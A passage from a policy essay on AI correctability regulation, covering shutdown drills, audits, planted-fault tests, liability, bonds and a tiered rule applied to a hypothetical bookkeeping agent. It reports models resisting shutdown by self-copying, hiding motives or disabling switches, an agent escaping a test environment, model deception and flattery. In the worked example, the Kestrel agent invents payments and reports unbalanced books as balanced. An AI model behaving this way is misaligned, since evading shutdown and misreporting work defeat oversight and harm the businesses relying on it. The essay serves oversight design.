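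The drawback appears in an emergency. In June 2026 no law specified what Anthropic had to be able to do with Fable 5, so the government improvised with export controls. Within days, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, two think tanks that favour light regulation, objected. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes their warning that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of this power would make companies "slow-walk new models". They did not propose a correction duty, but their complaint is also a reason to doubt the status quo, because a developer cannot prepare for an order without knowing what would trigger it.

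### A working off switch

A duty to keep a means of shutdown, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, is cheap to meet for a hosted model and easy to check with a timed drill.

Semafor points out that a capable model might resist by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already been caught trying all three. The developer should therefore put the switch in network controls and power supplies that the model has no permission to change. The inspector should run the drill while the model is working on long tasks, since an idle model has less reason to resist.

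Drills can give false reassurance if the company knows what to expect, so the regulator could choose the time, send a key manager home, and vary whether the company must shut down the whole model, a single capability, or access in one country. Even a demanding drill shows only how fast the company can respond, and the certificate should include that limitation.

A sudden shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the model. Suppose a hospital's model catches 50 prescription errors a week, and a newly discovered fault makes it cause one a week. Switching it off would leave 50 errors uncaught each week to prevent one. A regulator should therefore have to compare the two harms and use the narrowest order that deals with the fault. If the fault could help someone kill thousands of people, the hospital would have to lose the model despite those errors, so it should test its fallback beforehand.

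### A certified correction process

An auditor could check who watches for faults, who may restrict the model, how the developer tests a repair, and which version each customer runs. These checks would fill the gap left by an off switch, which provides no way to return a repaired model to service.

A developer could pass the audit with excellent documents that nobody follows. To catch this, the auditor could pick several old complaints at random and trace each one from the day it arrived to the day the last customer received the fix. A new company has no old complaints, so the auditor could send it some invented ones.

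The US may soon have auditors who could take on this work. Six members of Congress from both parties have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. It would help if that official also assigned them to developers, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can drop a strict one.

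### Repair of test faults

Seeded-fault tests provide the best evidence that a developer can diagnose a problem, but they are expensive. Suppose a test has 14 planted faults, and each takes four specialists two weeks at $10,000 per person per week. The test would cost $1.12 million before computing costs. That is less than 0.4% of the cost of a $300 million model, but 22% of the cost of a $5 million one.

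Sacks objected in this way to a plan for AI legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules too expensive for smaller rivals. He wrote that the big developers could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. People who want regulation have a related worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

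Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. A regulator could reduce this burden by testing only models that could do serious harm and by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Many custom models run on a larger company's hosted model, so that company could have its model tested once for all of them. But exempting all small models would be a mistake. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise. If a small firm builds a dangerous model, either the firm or the public has to pay for the test.

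Developers would also learn to pass the test. Some might do this by making their models easier to inspect, which would be a good result. Others might train their staff on the kinds of fault the tester used last time, or assemble a team just for the test. The tester would therefore need new kinds of fault each round, and should insist on testing the people who handle real incidents.

### Proof for any future fault

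No set of tests can show that a developer could repair every possible fault, because there is always another fault to try. The directors of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If so, developers also cannot promise that a model will act as intended after every repair they might need to make.

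The strictest rule also depends on what "repair" means. If it includes switching the model off, the developer of a hosted model can comply by having an off switch, at least if the model cannot escape. If the model has to work properly again afterwards, no developer can comply, so the rule would amount to a ban on releasing any model it covers.

### Why ask before release?

Fable 5 and GPT-4o both passed their developers' checks but showed faults within days of release. Better tests would have caught some of these faults, but a regulator should expect even better tests to miss others.

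The regulator also has more influence before release, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Nobody depends on the model yet, and the developer has a reason to produce evidence quickly because it wants permission to release the model.

Without a requirement, developers may also spend too little on repair. Suppose a correction team costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm. The team would cost the developer $10 million more than it saves, even though society would gain $80 million. Competition adds to the pressure to underspend. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

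The argument for requiring proof is weaker for faults that annoy paying customers, because the developer loses money until it fixes them. OpenAI rolled back a model that flattered users without a regulator forcing it to. The argument is strongest when the harm is to people other than the customers, as when criminals use a model to attack a hospital.

The most serious objection to a condition before release is that developers might use it as an excuse to test less. A company with a certificate could argue for releasing now and patching later. If OpenAI had held such a certificate in September 2026, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra and promised to train away the deception afterwards. A regulator can prevent the worst of this by giving no credit for correctability in the safety assessment, so that a known serious fault blocks release however good the repair team is. Some testing would still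 be lost, because specialists would spend time on planted faults that they could have spent looking for real ones.

### Using the power for political ends

A government that can make a developer change a dangerous model might also try to order changes to the model's answers about the government. China's rules already require companies to correct models that produce forbidden political speech. Such an order would be easier to carry out as developers get better at retraining models precisely.

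In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that the US government be able to block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up those dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November plan adds that a "well-defined administrative process" should govern such decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

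As a further safeguard, the law could let the regulator order a developer to stop a harm but not dictate the model's new answers. For example, the regulator could require that a model no longer help people make nerve agents, and the developer would decide how to do that. The regulator would also have to publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed. An official could still apply pressure in private, but the developer could refuse and point to the limits in the law.

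### What governments and companies have proposed

Several governments and companies want more power to stop dangerous models, but none of the proposals here would require developers to prove that a model can be corrected.

In June, Amodei compared leading models to aircraft and wrote that the government should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails to meet high safety standards. Reversing a release means withdrawing the model, which is only one kind of correction. Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry. He still opposes a general pause.

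OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. The proposal would require companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. Those safeguards could include a means of correction, but Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

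Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The first of his four guardrails is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This guardrail comes closest to correctability, but it is an aim for negotiations and includes no test.

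Earlier that month, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had gone into more detail. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of safety evidence before release, the lack of power to halt a model's use, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The list has no separate item on repair. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so Britain would need a new law before the institute could run compulsory tests.

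In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any attempt to regulate AI.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU's strict liability rules, which cover software, start on 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

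Liability could make a developer pay for a correction team even without an inspector. In the earlier example, if courts made the developer bear half the harm instead of a tenth, the team would save it $50 million a year and cost $20 million. The developer could also decide for itself which kinds of correction were worth paying for.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company with $2 billion in assets that causes $40 billion of damage can pay for only 5% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attackers used.

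Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem by providing more money. An insurer might also inspect developers and charge less to those that perform well in drills. But insurers have little claims history for AI, and a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They would probably charge high premiums for catastrophic risks or refuse to cover them.

A simpler rule is to require a bond, which the developer deposits before release and loses if it misses a correction deadline. With a $50 million bond, a developer that thinks it has a 5% chance of missing a deadline expects to lose $2.5 million, while one that thinks it has a 40% chance expects to lose $20 million. The bond therefore discourages the developers that trust their own repairs least, even if the regulator cannot tell which developers those are. It also gives developers a reason to hide faults,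 so somebody else has to be able to report a fault and start the countdown to the deadline. A fixed bond favours large firms even more than a test does, because a startup may be unable to spare the money.

### Staged release and stronger testing

Releasing a model to a small group first sounds as if it must reduce harm, but that depends on who the early users are.

Suppose a fault would cause 10 harmful events a day at full release, and one event in 100 is reported. On average, the developer hears about the fault after 100 events, or 10 days. If it releases the model to a random 1% of users, the same 100 events take almost three years, so the developer would probably expand access long before learning of the fault. If that 1% are instead specialists who report one event in five, the developer hears after about five events, or 50 days. The regulator should therefore ask for early users who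 are good at noticing and reporting faults. Any small first group also makes withdrawing the model less disruptive.

Stronger testing before release reduces the need for correction. If tests catch 90% of serious faults instead of 80%, half as many reach the public. For biological weapons, testing matters more than correction, because correcting a model after an attack is too late. But testers can look only for the kinds of faults they think of.

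### An illustrative rule

The following rule combines several of these ideas. The thresholds are invented, and it covers only hosted models.

| Tier | Models covered | Evidence before release | Tester | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those whose failure would cause only minor losses | An off switch and a contact for complaints | The developer | At release and after major changes |
| 2 | Those with over 10 million users, and agents that handle money, health or official records | Timed withdrawal and rollback drills, an audited correction process, and tested fallbacks for critical customers | An auditor assigned by the regulator | Every year, plus one unannounced drill |
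| 3 | Those that could seriously help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, or evade human control | Everything in tier 2, repair of at least 12 of 14 planted faults, and a staged release | A government institute | Before each new model and every six months |

The regulator would assign the tier based on what a skilled team can get the model to do, regardless of the company's size. All models would still have to pass ordinary safety tests first.

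The pass mark in tier 3 allows for bad luck. A developer that can repair 95% of such faults would pass about 97% of the time, and one that can repair only 60% would pass about 4% of the time. Developers in the middle are harder to judge, since one that can repair 80% would pass 45% of the time. Five attempts would raise the weakest developer's chance of passing at least once to 18%. The rule would therefore limit developers to two attempts a year, with new faults each time, and the institute would publish every result.

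**Deadlines.** The developer would have to stop the harm within half a day for a critical fault, two days for a high one, 12 days for a medium one and 60 days for a low one, counting from when anyone reported the fault. The repair itself would have no fixed deadline, but restrictions would stay in place until outsiders had tested the repair. The developer would also have to narrow any crude emergency filter within 60 days.

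**Appeal.** An order would take effect at once. The regulator would have to publish its reasons within two days, and an independent panel would rule within five. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the regulator produced new evidence or showed that the fault remained. Orders could cover only physical harm, major financial loss, cyberattacks and loss of control.

**Failure.** If a developer failed before release but its model had passed its safety tests, it could serve only a limited number of approved customers until it passed. A tier 3 developer that missed a deadline after release would lose part of a bond set in proportion to its revenue, while a tier 2 developer would pay a fine. Either would have to return to limited release. Faults that a developer found and reported itself would not count against it, but hiding one would bring the largest penalty.

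### Applying the rule to a bookkeeping agent

Kestrel is a hypothetical hosted agent that keeps accounts and writes software. Its developer sells it directly and through two cloud companies. Handling money alone would put it in tier 2, but a skilled team gets it to carry out most of a serious cyberattack, so the regulator assigns it to tier 3. Its safety filters block the attack well enough for it to pass the ordinary safety tests.

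On a day the institute chooses, the developer stops its own copies of Kestrel in three hours. One cloud company takes 19 hours to stop its copies because its contract requires a manager's signature, and the manager is on a flight. Since the limit for a critical fault is 12 hours, Kestrel fails the drill. The developer rewrites the contract and passes a second drill in five hours.

The planted faults are harder. The developer's team repairs 10 of 14 and misses most of the faults that appear only in long tasks. The developer therefore releases Kestrel to 50 approved customers, including several accounting firms that agree to check its work closely. Four months later, with better tools for reading long transcripts, the team repairs 12 of 14 new faults, and the developer can expand access. With so few faults tested, this result supports only the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the true success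 rate is above about 61%, so the institute keeps testing every six months.

Forty days after the full release, an accountant reports that when Kestrel cannot balance a set of books, it sometimes makes up a payment and presents the books as balanced. None of the 50 early customers had noticed. The regulator provisionally rates the fault as high, which gives the developer two days.

Nine hours after the report, the developer removes Kestrel's permission to change accounts but lets it keep reading them and answering questions. A payroll company that relies on Kestrel switches to the older software it had tested as a fallback. The developer considers a rollback, but the same test shows that the previous version also invents payments. The developer then searches its records of Kestrel's actions, finds 1,300 invented payments at 210 businesses, and tells each business which entries to correct.

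The developer appeals, arguing that the fault deserves only a medium rating. The panel agrees on the fifth day, but the restriction stays because the developer has not yet repaired the fault. Meanwhile, a minister asks the regulator to make the developer train Kestrel to stop criticising a new tax. The regulator refuses because the law gives it no such power.

After three weeks of retraining, Kestrel invents no payments in 300 trials. The institute then tries variants, and Kestrel still invents payments in six of 200 long tasks involving foreign currencies. The developer has to try again, and five weeks later the institute finds one failure in 500 varied trials. Kestrel gets its permission back in stages, while a separate program checks every payment Kestrel records against the bank's list.

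The rule worked in this case because an accountant happened to check the books. By then Kestrel had been inventing payments for months, and nothing in its developer's drills or test results would have led the accountant to check sooner.
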